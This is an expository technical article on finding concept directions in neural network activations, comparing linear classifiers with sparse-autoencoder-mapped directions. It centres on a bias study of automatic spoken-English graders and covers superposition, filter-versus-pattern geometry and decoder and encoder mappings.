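# Concept directions from sparse autoencoders: recoverability and sensitivity compared with linear classifiers

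## Concept directions, linear classifiers and sparse autoencoders

A concept direction is a vector in the space of a neural network's activations, the numbers the network computes between its input and its output. Researchers use it to represent one human-interpretable concept, such as "this picture shows stripes" or "this speaker's first language is Dutch". They can then investigate what information the network carries at a given point in the computation and whether the output depends on that information. Much of the literature calls this vector a concept activation vector, or CAV.

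The usual way to find a concept direction is to train a linear classifier on the activations. A newer method uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites each activation as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026), in *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*, tried both methods on two automatic graders of spoken English. The methods gave noticeably different results on whether the scores depended on things that should not matter in a language test, such as a candidate's age, gender or first language.

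### From activations to a direction

A neural network transforms its input in stages called layers. For each input, a layer produces a list of d numbers, called the activation vector h, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in d-dimensional space. The number d is the layer width. Labroo and colleagues worked with widths from 20 to 2,048. One of their graders builds on the language model BERT and takes only a transcript of the candidate's answers. The other builds on the speech model Whisper and takes both the transcript and the audio.

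Single coordinates are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore look for concepts in directions that combine many coordinates.

The method of finding concept directions with a classifier comes from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), usually cited by the name of its technique, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). The method defines a concept by examples. To study stripes, an analyst collects photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs, runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer. Each photograph's activations are treated as a point. If the layer contains information about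 stripes, the points for the striped photographs tend to form one cluster and those for the random photographs another, though the two may overlap a good deal. The concept need not be among the labels the network was trained on, and for some concepts Kim and colleagues used only about 30 images from a search engine.

A linear classifier then looks for a flat boundary between the clouds. It has a weight vector v and an offset b, computes v·h + b for each example, and predicts "concept present" when the result is positive. Labroo and colleagues fitted theirs by minimising the hinge loss,

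L(v, b) = Σᵢ max{0, 1 − tᵢ (v·hᵢ + b)},

where tᵢ is +1 for an example with the concept and −1 for one without. A positive example with a classifier output of 1.7 costs nothing, because it lies on the correct side with room to spare. At 0.3 it is still on the correct side but too near the boundary, and costs 0.7; at −0.5 it is on the wrong side and costs 1.5. To this sum they added an L2 penalty, a charge on the squared length of v that discourages extreme weights. (The "L2" in their title has nothing to do with it and means "second language".) They also gave the rarer class more weight. Only 135 of their 1,657 training speakers had Dutch as a first language, so a classifier that answered "not Dutch" every time would be right for 92% of speakers and would have found nothing.

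The vector v serves as the concept direction because it is perpendicular to the boundary, where v·h + b = 0, and points towards the side with the concept. A small step along v raises the classifier's output more than a step of the same length in any other direction. The length of v doesn't matter here, and researchers usually rescale it. A direction obtained this way, from the activations themselves, is called a dense direction.

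A classifier returns a vector for any set of examples, and Kim and colleagues pointed out that even random images yield a CAV. They therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times with fresh random counterexamples, and kept a concept only if the results were consistent across runs. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) lists alternatives to the classifier, including subtracting the mean of one set of activations from the mean of the other. The two methods can give different vectors, because the direction that best detects a concept (a filter) need not be the direction along which activations change when the concept changes (a pattern).

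Work on concept directions also assumes that a concept corresponds to a single direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of this assumption, that networks represent every feature they use as a linear direction, from a weak version, that they represent some features this way. The strong version has known counterexamples, such as the circle in which several language models arrange the days of the week. The weak version is hard to refute, and whether a linear classifier finds a concept depends heavily on how the researcher defines it. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy. When researchers relabelled the same stones as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99%. When a classifier fails, the cause may therefore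 be a badly chosen concept as easily as missing information.

### Reading a concept and depending on it

Suppose an examiner marks a pile of handwritten essays, some in blue ink and some in black. Anyone can sort the pile by colour without a mistake, but that doesn't show whether colour affects the marks. To find out, we would have to copy an essay in the other ink and see whether the examiner gives it a different mark.

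Recoverability is how well a linear classifier on a layer's activations separates examples with the concept from examples without it. Sensitivity is how much the network's output changes when the activation moves along the concept direction. Labroo and colleagues measured sensitivity by the alignment between the direction and the gradient of the score. Schnoor and colleagues make the same distinction, treating classification accuracy as evidence about whether the network encodes a concept and a directional derivative as evidence about whether the prediction uses it.

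In the Whisper grader, a layer contained information about a speaker's gender that had little effect on the score. The grader takes audio, so it has access to the pitch of a voice. At the 2,048-dimensional layer that feeds the final scoring stage, a classifier identified gender with 85% balanced accuracy on the speakers it was trained on. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for the two groups, and would be 50% by chance. But moving along the gender direction barely changed the score. On a scale where 1 means no sensitivity and 0 means that the direction points exactly the way the score increases, the gender direction had a value of 1.02.

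In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how studies from 2016 to 2019 used such classifiers, known as probes, to catalogue a wide range of information in network activations. These studies often showed only that the information was present. Amnesic probing, a technique from 2021, removes the information that a probe has identified and measures how the network's behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts that, in these tests, a probe's performance was a poor guide to how much the information mattered for the task.

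A concept can also be hard to recover from activations that affect the model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports experiments on an image model that counts objects. In the model's middle layers, the activations at image patches containing objects held only weak traces of the total count, but replacing them could change the model's answer. In the final layer, a classifier could read the count accurately from those patches, but replacing their activations had little effect. Recoverability, whether low or high, therefore doesn't establish whether a concept biases the model.

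### Superposition

In a space of d dimensions, at most d directions can be perpendicular to one another, but a network may have many more than d features to represent. According to the superposition hypothesis, the network represents them with directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which overlap slightly.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this in very small networks. They trained a network to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions and recover them using a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, pointing towards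 the corners of a pentagon.

This arrangement causes interference between features. Neighbouring corners of the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers at 0.31 on each of its two neighbours. It registers as negative on the other two corners, and the ReLU removes those negative values. Interference is worse when two features are active at once. If we number the corners in order, features one and three, both at strength 1, add up to a vector of length 0.62 that points exactly along feature two. The activation is then the same as if only feature two were active, at strength 0.62. The arrangement works only because the features are rare and seldom coincide. Interference is much less of a problem in larger spaces, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

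It is less certain how far this describes large networks, and Elhage and colleagues themselves thought it very unclear what to generalise from their toy models. If it does hold, it causes two problems for dense directions, which Labroo and colleagues describe. A layer may encode a concept that no flat boundary can separate. Or the classifier may succeed, but with a vector that mixes the concept with others that tend to accompany it. In their data, Dutch speakers' proficiency scores were on average 0.82 points higher than the rest, on a scale from 0 to 6, so a direction for "Dutch" could easily include some proficiency.

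### The TopK sparse autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input from an intermediate code. Ordinary autoencoders use a code shorter than the input, which forces them to compress it. A sparse autoencoder uses a code longer than the input but limits how many entries can be active at once. If activations are sums of a few features from a large set, each entry of the code may come to represent one feature.

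Labroo and colleagues used the TopK version, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, developed at OpenAI for language models. It works as follows. The encoder multiplies the activation h by a matrix W_E and adds an offset b_E, which gives m numbers, where m is larger than d. A ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. The TopK operation then keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero as well:

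z = TopK(ReLU(W_E h + b_E)).

Each entry of z is a latent. The dictionary width, m, is the number of latents, and the active budget, k, is the maximum number that can be active on one input. Labroo and colleagues chose 6,144 latents and a budget of 480 for the 2,048-dimensional layer of the Whisper grader.

The decoder turns the code back into an activation by a linear formula, ĥ = W_D z + b_D. The matrix W_D has m columns, one per latent, and each column is a vector of length d. Writing wⱼ for the j-th column, the reconstruction is

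ĥ = b_D + z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_m w_m.

So each latent adds its decoder column to the reconstruction, scaled by how active the latent is, and at most k columns contribute to any one activation's reconstruction. Each latent's decoder column is therefore a direction in the original layer's activation space.

In the pentagon example, TopK removes the interference that the ReLU leaves behind. Suppose the autoencoder has five latents and a budget of k = 1, its encoder rows and decoder columns are both the five corner directions, and its offsets are zero. When feature one is active at strength 1, the encoder computes 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU removes the two negative values, TopK removes the two values of 0.31, and the decoder returns feature one exactly. The choice of k matters because a budget of one would fail if two features were active together.

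The autoencoder learns its directions by adjusting its matrices and offsets to minimise the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² over many recorded activations, while the network under study stays fixed. Earlier sparse autoencoders added a penalty on the total size of the latents to keep most of them at zero. Gao and colleagues dropped this penalty, partly because it also shrinks the active latents towards zero, and partly because TopK lets the researcher set the number of active latents directly.

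This loss does not include the original network's output. Two reconstruction errors of the same size therefore add the same amount to the loss, even if only one of them would change a candidate's score. Bricken and colleagues noted that their training did not use a feature's downstream effects, and they considered this an advantage because those effects could then serve as an independent check. But ignoring the output can lead to reconstructions that make the network's predictions much worse. Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4, then ran GPT-4 with the reconstructions in place of its own activations. Its predictions dropped to the level they would expect from a model trained with 10% of the computing power.

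Sparse autoencoders also assume that concepts are directions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that concepts with a continuous range, such as temperature or colour, often form curved shapes in a language model's activations. The autoencoders they studied tended to split each shape into fragments across many latents, none of which represented the whole shape.

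### Finding a concept direction through the sparse code

The procedure that Labroo and colleagues tested combines the classifier with the autoencoder. It has three steps:

1. Encode every activation with the trained autoencoder, and keep the latents z.
2. Train the same kind of linear classifier as before, with the same concept labels, on the latents. Its weight vector has m entries, one for each latent.
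3. Use the decoder columns to carry that weight vector back to activation space. The result is the mapped direction, a vector of length d whose sensitivity one can measure exactly as for the dense direction.

Labroo and colleagues found that the concepts were easier to separate in the sparse code than in the activations. For most concepts, however, the mapped direction showed less sensitivity than the dense one, and the reduction was largest in the narrowest layer, which has only 20 dimensions.

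## What makes a concept direction clean

Labroo and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, hoping to find "cleaner" concept directions. "Clean" has several senses, and a direction may be clean in one but not another.

"Clean" has three meanings for concept directions. The first is that the direction matches the change the concept makes to the activation. Suppose we could change only one concept in an input, and this moved the activation from h to h + p. A direction v is clean if it points the same way as p, so that the cosine of the angle between them is 1. The second is that v is nearly perpendicular to the directions of other concepts, so that a step along v moves the activation very little along those directions. The third applies to removing a direction, which researchers do by subtracting the part of each activation that lies along v, leaving h − (v·h)v when v has length 1. The removal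 is clean if it takes away the concept and leaves the network's other behaviour unchanged.

These meanings can conflict. For example, in Elhage and colleagues' small network, which arranged five features as a pentagon, the direction of feature one is perfectly aligned with feature one but has a cosine of 0.31 with each of its neighbours. Removing that direction leaves feature three, which points 144 degrees away, with only about 35% of its strength along its own direction.

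Sensitivity measures how the score changes when the concept changes, so alignment matters most for it. Alignment is also the hardest of the three to check. The true direction p for "Dutch" is unknown because nobody can record the same candidate giving the same answers with a different first language.

### Filters and patterns

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) argue in *Navigating Neural Space* that a linear classifier generally gives the wrong vector for recovering a concept's true direction p. They build on the distinction between filters and patterns that Haufe and colleagues (2014) drew in brain imaging. The classifier's weights are a filter and p is the pattern, and they differ because a good filter also has to cancel noise.

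A layer with two dimensions is enough to show this. Let the concept add (1, 0) to the activation, so that the pattern is (1, 0). Everything else that varies between inputs counts as noise, with the covariance matrix

Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]].

In a simple example with two coordinates, the concept shifts the first by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. Each coordinate has a noise variance of 1, and the correlation between their noise is 0.8. The second coordinate alone contains no information about the concept, but it helps a classifier because most of the noise in the first coordinate appears in the second. Subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate from the first keeps the shift of 1 and cuts the noise variance from 1 to 0.36. If the noise is normally distributed and half the examples have the concept, accuracy rises from 69% to 80%.

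The best filter is proportional to Σ⁻¹p, which here gives (1, −0.8). This is about 39 degrees away from the pattern.

Suppose the network's output depends only on the second coordinate, so that its gradient is (0, 1). Changing the concept has no effect on the output, so the pattern's cosine with the gradient is 0, as it should be. The filter's cosine is −0.8/√1.64, or about −0.62. On Labroo and colleagues' scale, which subtracts the cosine from 1, the filter would score 1.62, and an auditor would conclude that the concept strongly lowers the output. The filter can also miss a real effect. If the gradient points along (0.8, 1), the concept raises the output and the pattern's cosine is about 0.62, but the filter is perpendicular to the gradient and shows no sensitivity.

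With enough data, one can convert a filter into a pattern. Writing z = w·h for the filter's output, the formula from Haufe and colleagues is

pattern = cov[h, z] / var[z],

which returns exactly (1, 0) in the example. For a concept that is either present or absent, Pahde and colleagues show that the pattern is simply the difference between the two groups' mean activations.

The gap between filter and pattern depends partly on the classifier's settings. A strong L2 penalty also shrinks the weights that only cancel noise. In ridge regression, a close relative of the classifier that Labroo and colleagues used, the penalty in effect adds a constant to each variance in Σ. Adding 1 changes the filter from (1, −0.8) to (1, −0.4), which reduces its angle to the pattern from 39 degrees to 22.

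Whether a filter or a pattern is better depends on the task. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, pair a filter, which reads a concept from an image model's activations, with a pattern, which writes it into them. The filter finds which parts of an image contain sky. Moving the activation along the pattern shows how the prediction responds to more or less sky. Measuring how much the sky in one particular image contributed to the prediction requires both. By this division, a bias study that measures sensitivity along a classifier's weights uses the filter for a task that requires the pattern.

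### Experiments with known directions

To test their argument, Pahde and colleagues used concepts they could add or remove. They put timestamps on 1% of the melanoma images in a collection of skin photographs, and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group of a bone-age dataset. They also generated pictures of artificial birds in ten classes, each defined by one part, such as a wing or a beak, while the other parts varied at random. For each dataset, they made pairs of images that differed only in the concept, and took the difference between the two activations as the true direction.

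In a comparison across all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an image classifier, the filters separated images with the concept from images without it better than the patterns did. The patterns had a higher cosine similarity with the true direction at every layer and on all three datasets. Rescaling the activations before training brought the filters closer to the true direction, but the patterns remained closer.

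The bird images also allowed a test of sensitivity. A network trained on them has to use the defining part, because nothing else in the picture identifies the class. Pahde and colleagues calculated the TCAV score, the fraction of images with the concept for which a small step along the direction raises the output for the class. A score of 0.5 means no consistent influence, while 0 or 1 means a fully consistent one. Patterns reached these extremes on all three networks. Filters reached them on ResNet18 but not on VGG16 or EfficientNet-B0, so they understated how much those two networks depended on the defining part.

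These results favour the pattern partly because of how the experiments were designed. If researchers add a timestamp to images regardless of their other content, the average difference between paired images is almost the same as the difference between the two group means. Real concepts, however, are correlated with other concepts, and Pahde and colleagues leave separating them to future research. That separation is the main difficulty in the speaking data, where a difference of means for "Dutch" would include the Dutch speakers' higher proficiency.

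In the two-dimensional example, suppose that people with the concept also tend to be higher on some other factor, which shifts their mean by 0.5 along the second coordinate. The difference between the means becomes (1, 0.5), and the best filter becomes proportional to (1, −0.5). The concept itself still has no effect on an output that depends only on the second coordinate, so both directions should have a cosine of 0 with that output's gradient. Instead, the difference of means has a cosine of +0.45 and the filter has −0.45.

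Better alignment did not guarantee clean removal either. Pahde and colleagues fine-tuned networks with a penalty on sensitivity to the timestamp direction, to stop them from using timestamps as a shortcut to the diagnosis. In ResNet18, the pattern, which was the better-aligned direction, removed more of the shortcut than the filter did. Correcting with the pattern raised accuracy on test images that all had timestamps from 54% to 73%, compared with 59% for the filter. But it also did more damage, lowering accuracy on images without timestamps from 84% to 76%, compared with 82% for the filter.

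### The argument for sparse autoencoders

Labroo and colleagues' case for learning a concept direction on the latents, when laid out in full, has five premises:

1. Layers store many concepts in superposition, as overlapping directions.
2. A classifier on the activations therefore mixes the intended concept with factors that correlate with it.
3. The latents of a sparse autoencoder separate these factors.
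4. A classifier trained on the latents gives its weight to the latents that represent the concept.
5. The decoder carries that choice back to activation space intact.

The premise about mixing is the safest. In the example above, correlated noise moved the filter 39 degrees even without superposition. Superposition makes such mixing more likely because interference between overlapping features also creates correlated noise. The last premise depends on linear algebra and on how well the autoencoder reconstructs the layer. The argument depends mainly on the two claims about latents.

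### Do latents separate the factors?

If sparse autoencoders separated factors perfectly, each factor would have one latent, active when the factor is present and inactive otherwise. *A is for Absorption* (2024) tested this with a concept that has an unambiguous answer, the first letter of a word. The study used Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 language models, and trained classifiers that could use only one latent, then two, and so on. Adding a second latent made little difference for words beginning with N but sharply raised the classifier's score for words beginning with L, which indicates that the autoencoder had divided the L concept between latents. This division, called feature splitting, occurred more often in sparser autoencoders.

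Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose one latent represents words beginning with L and another represents the word "lion". Because "lion" begins with L, the autoencoder can use one fewer active latent by including the "L" information in the decoder column for "lion". The "L" latent then does not activate on "lion", though it works normally on most other L words. A classifier for words beginning with L must give weight to the "lion" latent to detect that word, but that latent's decoder column also contains whatever else the network represents about lions. The study found higher rates of absorption in wider and sparser autoencoders, so a larger dictionary is not a simple remedy.

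*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains such mismatches by treating a concept as the set of inputs to which people would apply it, and a latent as the set of inputs that activate it. These sets need not match. For example, tigers may activate three latents, one of which also responds to cars.

Zhang and colleagues also prove when latents can separate a concept exactly, for autoencoders that use a ReLU without TopK. A single latent can do this only if a linear classifier on the original activations could too, so one latent offers no advantage in principle. If we require several latents to be active together, they can separate a cluster that other clusters surround. Even this fails when examples without the concept lie inside the smallest convex region that contains all the examples with it. They conclude that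 feature splitting can help to separate concepts but does not always work, especially where one concept is a special case of another.

Their theorems concern what some choice of weights could achieve, but training may not find those weights. The theorems also do not carry over directly to the TopK version that Labroo and colleagues used, because whether a latent is active there also depends on how strongly the other latents respond. The set of inputs that activate a latent can therefore consist of several separate regions.

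Continuous concepts raise a different problem. Bhalla and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 latents on artificial 128-dimensional data built from known curved shapes. When about four latents could be active per input, small groups of latents covered whole shapes. When far more could be active, many redundant latents responded to each point and lost their specificity. Age and proficiency are also continuous, but Labroo and colleagues split them at thresholds such as "30 or younger".

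Bhalla and colleagues nevertheless defend sparse autoencoders against some criticisms. They argue that if an autoencoder reconstructs the activations well, its latents must preserve the shape, even if it is split across several latents. In their view, many negative results come from treating single latents as concepts when only a group of latents has a clear meaning. This defence supports the method discussed here, since a classifier can combine any number of latents. It also implies that individual latents often do not correspond to separate factors.

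### Comparisons with random dictionaries

A more basic objection is that latents may look meaningful even when the autoencoder has learned little. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and added together about 20 of them for each example. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, which matched the data.

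When all features were equally common, the TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, a variant that applies the budget across a batch of examples, recovered only three of the 3,200, although its reconstructions explained about two-thirds of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as seems to be the case in real networks, TopK's recovery rate fell to 43%, and three other designs recovered only 7–9%. Almost all of the recovered features were among the most common. TopK clearly did best, which supports Labroo and colleagues' choice of design, but more than half of the true features still had no matching latent when feature frequencies varied.

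The true features in real activations are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues used a different check. They trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 while keeping some of the weights at or near their random starting values. In one version, the decoder columns never changed. In another, each column could move only within 37 degrees of its starting point. With that limit, in a space of 2,304 dimensions, the chance that any of the 73,728 columns could reach a given direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. If the usual tests measured whether an autoencoder had found the network's own features, both versions should have failed them badly.

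The autoencoders that were not fully trained came close to matching those that were. The best of them scored 0.87, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, on how well a language model could describe the latents. The scores were 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting a concept from a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing one fact without disturbing others. The fully trained versions were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on concept detection and in 20 of 30 on editing, but the differences were usually small. TopK autoencoders followed the same pattern, so their success on the artificial data did not carry over.

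The columns may still work as a group, since a sum of random columns can point in any direction, even one that no single column matches. This matters for a mapped direction, which is such a sum. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by letting a classifier use the five best latents for each concept. The gap in favour of full training widened, but only to between 3.0% and 7.9%. The test only partly settles the question, because five latents are very few compared with the thousands that an unrestricted classifier may use.

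In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that autoencoders trained on language models with random weights produced latents about as interpretable as those from trained models, possibly because even a random network preserves some of the structure of its input. A latent with an easily described meaning may therefore reflect the text more than anything the model has learned.

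Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of the autoencoders themselves. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, supports this reading with a test in which an autoencoder with a frozen random decoder did markedly worse than trained ones. In the test, researchers changed a few latents to try to control the mechanism a language model uses to complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something.

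*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) gives further evidence that training makes an autoencoder's latents more useful. It replaced the trained encoder with a random one of the same width (131,072 latents) and about the same average number of active latents, and compared how well each matched corresponding terms, for example between two biomedical vocabularies. The trained latents scored 0.10–0.13 higher than the random ones on a ranking measure that runs from 0 to 1, and the random ones scored lower than the plain activations. The comparison was slightly unfair to the random encoder, because 11% of its latents never became active on a sample of the data and a typical input activated far fewer of them than the average. Training still seems to help, but success in matching terms doesn't show that each latent stands for a separate factor.

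Labroo and colleagues used four criteria to choose their autoencoders. One was decoder coherence, the average absolute cosine between decoder columns, which should be near zero. It measures cleanness in the sense of low overlap. Low coherence rules out redundant columns, but it can't show that any column represents a concept. In 2,048 dimensions, two random directions have an absolute cosine of about 0.02 on average, so a dictionary of random columns would also meet this criterion.

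### A classifier on latents is still a filter

Even if an autoencoder produced one latent for each factor, the classifier that Labroo and colleagues train on the latents would still minimise the same hinge loss as before. That loss rewards separation, so the classifier would give weight to any latent that helps cancel noise, even if it is unrelated to the concept.

The two-dimensional example applies almost unchanged if the two coordinates are latents, one for the concept and one for an unrelated factor, with decoder columns (1, 0) and (0, 1). This ignores the fact that latents can't be negative. If the noise in the two latents still has a correlation of 0.8, the best weights are again proportional to (1, −0.8). The decoder turns them into the direction (1, −0.8), which has the same false sensitivity of −0.62 as before, even though the latents separate the factors perfectly. An autoencoder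 helps only if its latents are less correlated than the activations, or if one latent detects the concept so well that the classifier gains little from the others.

Some correlations also come from the speakers rather than the network, such as the one between being Dutch and being proficient. Even if an autoencoder separated the two perfectly, with one latent for a Dutch accent and another for fluent speech, both latents would still help predict who is Dutch. The classifier can reduce its loss by giving weight to fluency, and the mapped direction then includes proficiency, just as a dense direction would.

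The L2 penalty also spreads weight over related latents. If feature splitting has produced two latents that always respond identically, a weight of 1 on one of them adds 1 to the squared length of the weight vector. A weight of 0.5 on each gives the same output but adds only 0.5, so the penalty favours using both. It also favours many small weights over one large one when latents only partly overlap, and each weighted latent adds its decoder column to the concept direction. So even when a single latent represents the concept well, the classifier's weight vector will usually include many others.

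## Mapping a direction from the latents back to activations

The classifier trained on the latents has a weight vector w_z and an intercept b_z. Measuring sensitivity first requires mapping w_z back to activation space. In the widest layer of the Whisper grader, this converts 6,144 weights into 2,048 coordinates. The mapping can use either the decoder or the encoder, and the choice can change the conclusion about whether a concept affects the score.

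### The decoder map

Suppose the latents move from z to z + εw_z, where ε is a small number. The decoder is linear, so the reconstruction changes from W_D z + b_D to W_D z + εW_D w_z + b_D. Subtracting one from the other leaves εW_D w_z, so the direction is

W_D w_z,

the sum of the decoder columns, each multiplied by the classifier's weight for its latent. Both z and b_D cancel, which makes the direction the same for every input. Labroo and colleagues used this map. They note that the result always lies in the span of the decoder columns, so it may be unreliable if the autoencoder reconstructs the relevant part of the activation space badly.

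This derivation starts with a movement of the latents along w_z, but moving the activation along W_D w_z would not, in general, reproduce that movement. A step of εW_D w_z would change the encoder's outputs, before the ReLU and TopK, by εW_E W_D w_z, and W_E W_D cannot be the identity matrix because there are more latents than dimensions. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, study the diagonal of this matrix. Each entry is the inner product of a latent's encoder row with its own decoder column, which they call the alignment score. In the autoencoders they examined, many latents scored near 1, but a substantial fraction scored near 0. If a latent scores near 0, adding its decoder column to the activation barely changes that latent.

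### The encoder map

The other map starts from the classifier's output and works out how it changes when the activation moves. The encoder is not linear, but Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, show that it is made of linear pieces. The activation space divides into regions, and within a region the same latents are active and the autoencoder is one fixed matrix plus an offset. Let M(h) be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every latent that is active at h and a 0 for every other latent. Then z = M(h)(W_E h + b_E), and the classifier's output is

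w_z·z + b_z = (W_Eᵀ M(h) w_z)·h + w_z·M(h)b_E + b_z.

Inside a region, this output rises fastest along

W_Eᵀ M(h) w_z,

the sum of the active latents' encoder rows, each multiplied by the classifier's weight. Inactive latents drop out, a simplification that *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also uses to compute derivatives through TopK cheaply.

The encoder map gives a different direction for each set of active latents and is valid only for small steps. When a latent is no longer among the k largest, its value drops abruptly to zero, so the classifier's output can jump too.

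The two maps give the same direction at h, though possibly with different lengths, if every latent with a non-zero weight is active there and every encoder row is the same positive multiple of its decoder column. Some autoencoders enforce the second condition by using the same weights in the encoder and decoder, but the TopK version does not. An alignment score of 1 does not guarantee the second condition, because Brzozowski and Chung show that an encoder row with that score equals the decoder column divided by its squared length, plus any vector perpendicular to the column.

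### One classifier, two results

The maps can disagree even in a two-dimensional layer with a classifier that uses a single latent. Suppose the latent has encoder row (1, −0.75), decoder column (1, 0) and no offset, and the classifier gives it a weight of 1. The latent's alignment score is 1. Suppose also that the gradient of the score is (0.6, 0.8).

The decoder map gives (1, 0), whose cosine with the gradient is 0.6. Wherever the latent is active, the encoder map gives (1, −0.75), whose inner product with the gradient is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so its cosine is also 0. On Labroo and colleagues' scale, where 1 means no sensitivity, the same classifier scores 0.4 with the decoder map and 1 with the encoder map.

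The correct result depends on how the concept changes the activation. If the concept adds (1, 0), and the noise in the two coordinates has equal variance and a correlation of 0.75, then the best filter is (1, −0.75) and the pattern is (1, 0). The score rises with the concept, but the encoder map does not capture this increase.

We can expect decoder columns in general to behave more like patterns because, as Budd and colleagues point out, fitting the decoder for a fixed encoder is an ordinary least-squares regression of the activations on the latents. With one latent, that regression gives cov[h, z]/var[z], which is the formula for turning a filter into a pattern. In the example, it gives exactly (1, 0), provided the latent stays active.

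With many latents, the decoder map falls short of this. If the decoder has reached the least-squares solution, the pattern that belongs to the classifier's output s = w_z·z is

cov[h, s]/var[s] = W_D Σ_z w_z / var[s],

where Σ_z is the covariance matrix of the latents. The decoder map leaves out Σ_z, so it gives the pattern only in special cases, such as when the latents are uncorrelated and have equal variances. In the earlier example of two latents with correlated noise, multiplying by Σ_z first turns the classifier's weights from (1, −0.8) into (0.36, 0), and the false sensitivity disappears. In practice one could compute cov[h, s] straight from the recorded activations without using the decoder at all. This would still not separate a first language from the proficiency that accompanies it.

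### Why the intercept does not carry over

The intercept b_z does not carry over to the mapped direction, because it sets the threshold for w_z·z rather than for the projection of an activation onto W_D w_z. Suppose the classifier in the one-latent example predicts the concept when the latent exceeds 0.5, so that b_z = −0.5. The activation (1, 1) gives the latent a value of 0.25, so the classifier predicts that the concept is absent. The projection of the same activation onto the mapped direction (1, 0) is 1, and adding b_z gives 0.5, which predicts that the concept is present.

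Within one region, the encoder map reproduces the classifier's output exactly, with intercept w_z·M(h)b_E + b_z. This intercept changes with the set of active latents, so no single value works for all inputs. Labroo and colleagues therefore treat the mapped result only as a direction, which is enough for sensitivity. Detecting the concept with it requires a new threshold. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) chose theirs on the training data in *SWORDBENCH*, a benchmark of concept directions in image models.

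### Inactive latents and negative weights

At most 480 of the 6,144 latents in the widest Whisper layer can be active for one speaker. If the classifier gives every latent some weight, at least 92% of the columns in the decoder map belong to latents that are inactive for that speaker. These columns can change the result a lot. If the example gains a second latent, inactive at h, with weight 1 and decoder column (0, 1), the decoder map becomes (1, 1) and its cosine with the gradient rises from 0.6 to 0.99. The encoder map's cosine stays at 0.

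Counting inactive latents is sometimes appropriate. For example, a latent for Dutch pronunciation may be inactive for a Thai speaker, but we have to switch it on to see how the score would change if the speaker were Dutch. The encoder map cannot switch it on, and if none of the latents with non-zero weights is active, it gives the zero vector, which has no direction. The decoder map does include inactive latents, but it adds up every latent that helps to identify Dutch speakers anywhere in the data, even those that would never be active together.

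A latent's decoder column can closely match a feature's direction even if the latent never activates when that feature is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained autoencoders on a toy network that stored 22 features in eight dimensions, then looked for a decoder column close to each feature's direction, ignoring sign. In a well-trained autoencoder, 2 of the 22 matching latents were never active when their feature was present, compared with 17 in a poorly trained one.

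Some of these failures occur when the network stores two features as opposite directions. The decoder column of a latent for one feature also lies along the other, with the sign reversed, but the ReLU holds the latent at zero whenever the other feature is present. Setting the latent to zero therefore has no effect on the other feature, but moving the activation along the decoder column still changes that feature strongly and specifically. There is little evidence from real models so far. In a published autoencoder for GPT-2 small, Bal found matches for only 7 of 83 concepts, and one of the seven had this problem.

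The classifier gives negative weights to latents that are more active when the concept is absent, and the decoder map subtracts those latents' columns, as if the latents had decreased. But a latent at zero cannot decrease, so z + εw_z may be a code that the encoder could never produce. One can still measure the sensitivity of W_D w_z, but in that case the vector does not correspond to a possible change in the latents.

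Latents that are more active when a concept is absent are common. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) compared latent activations for Gemma 2 2B on answers that did and did not show corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction. Of the latents active on either kind of answer, 51.2% were more active on answers without it.

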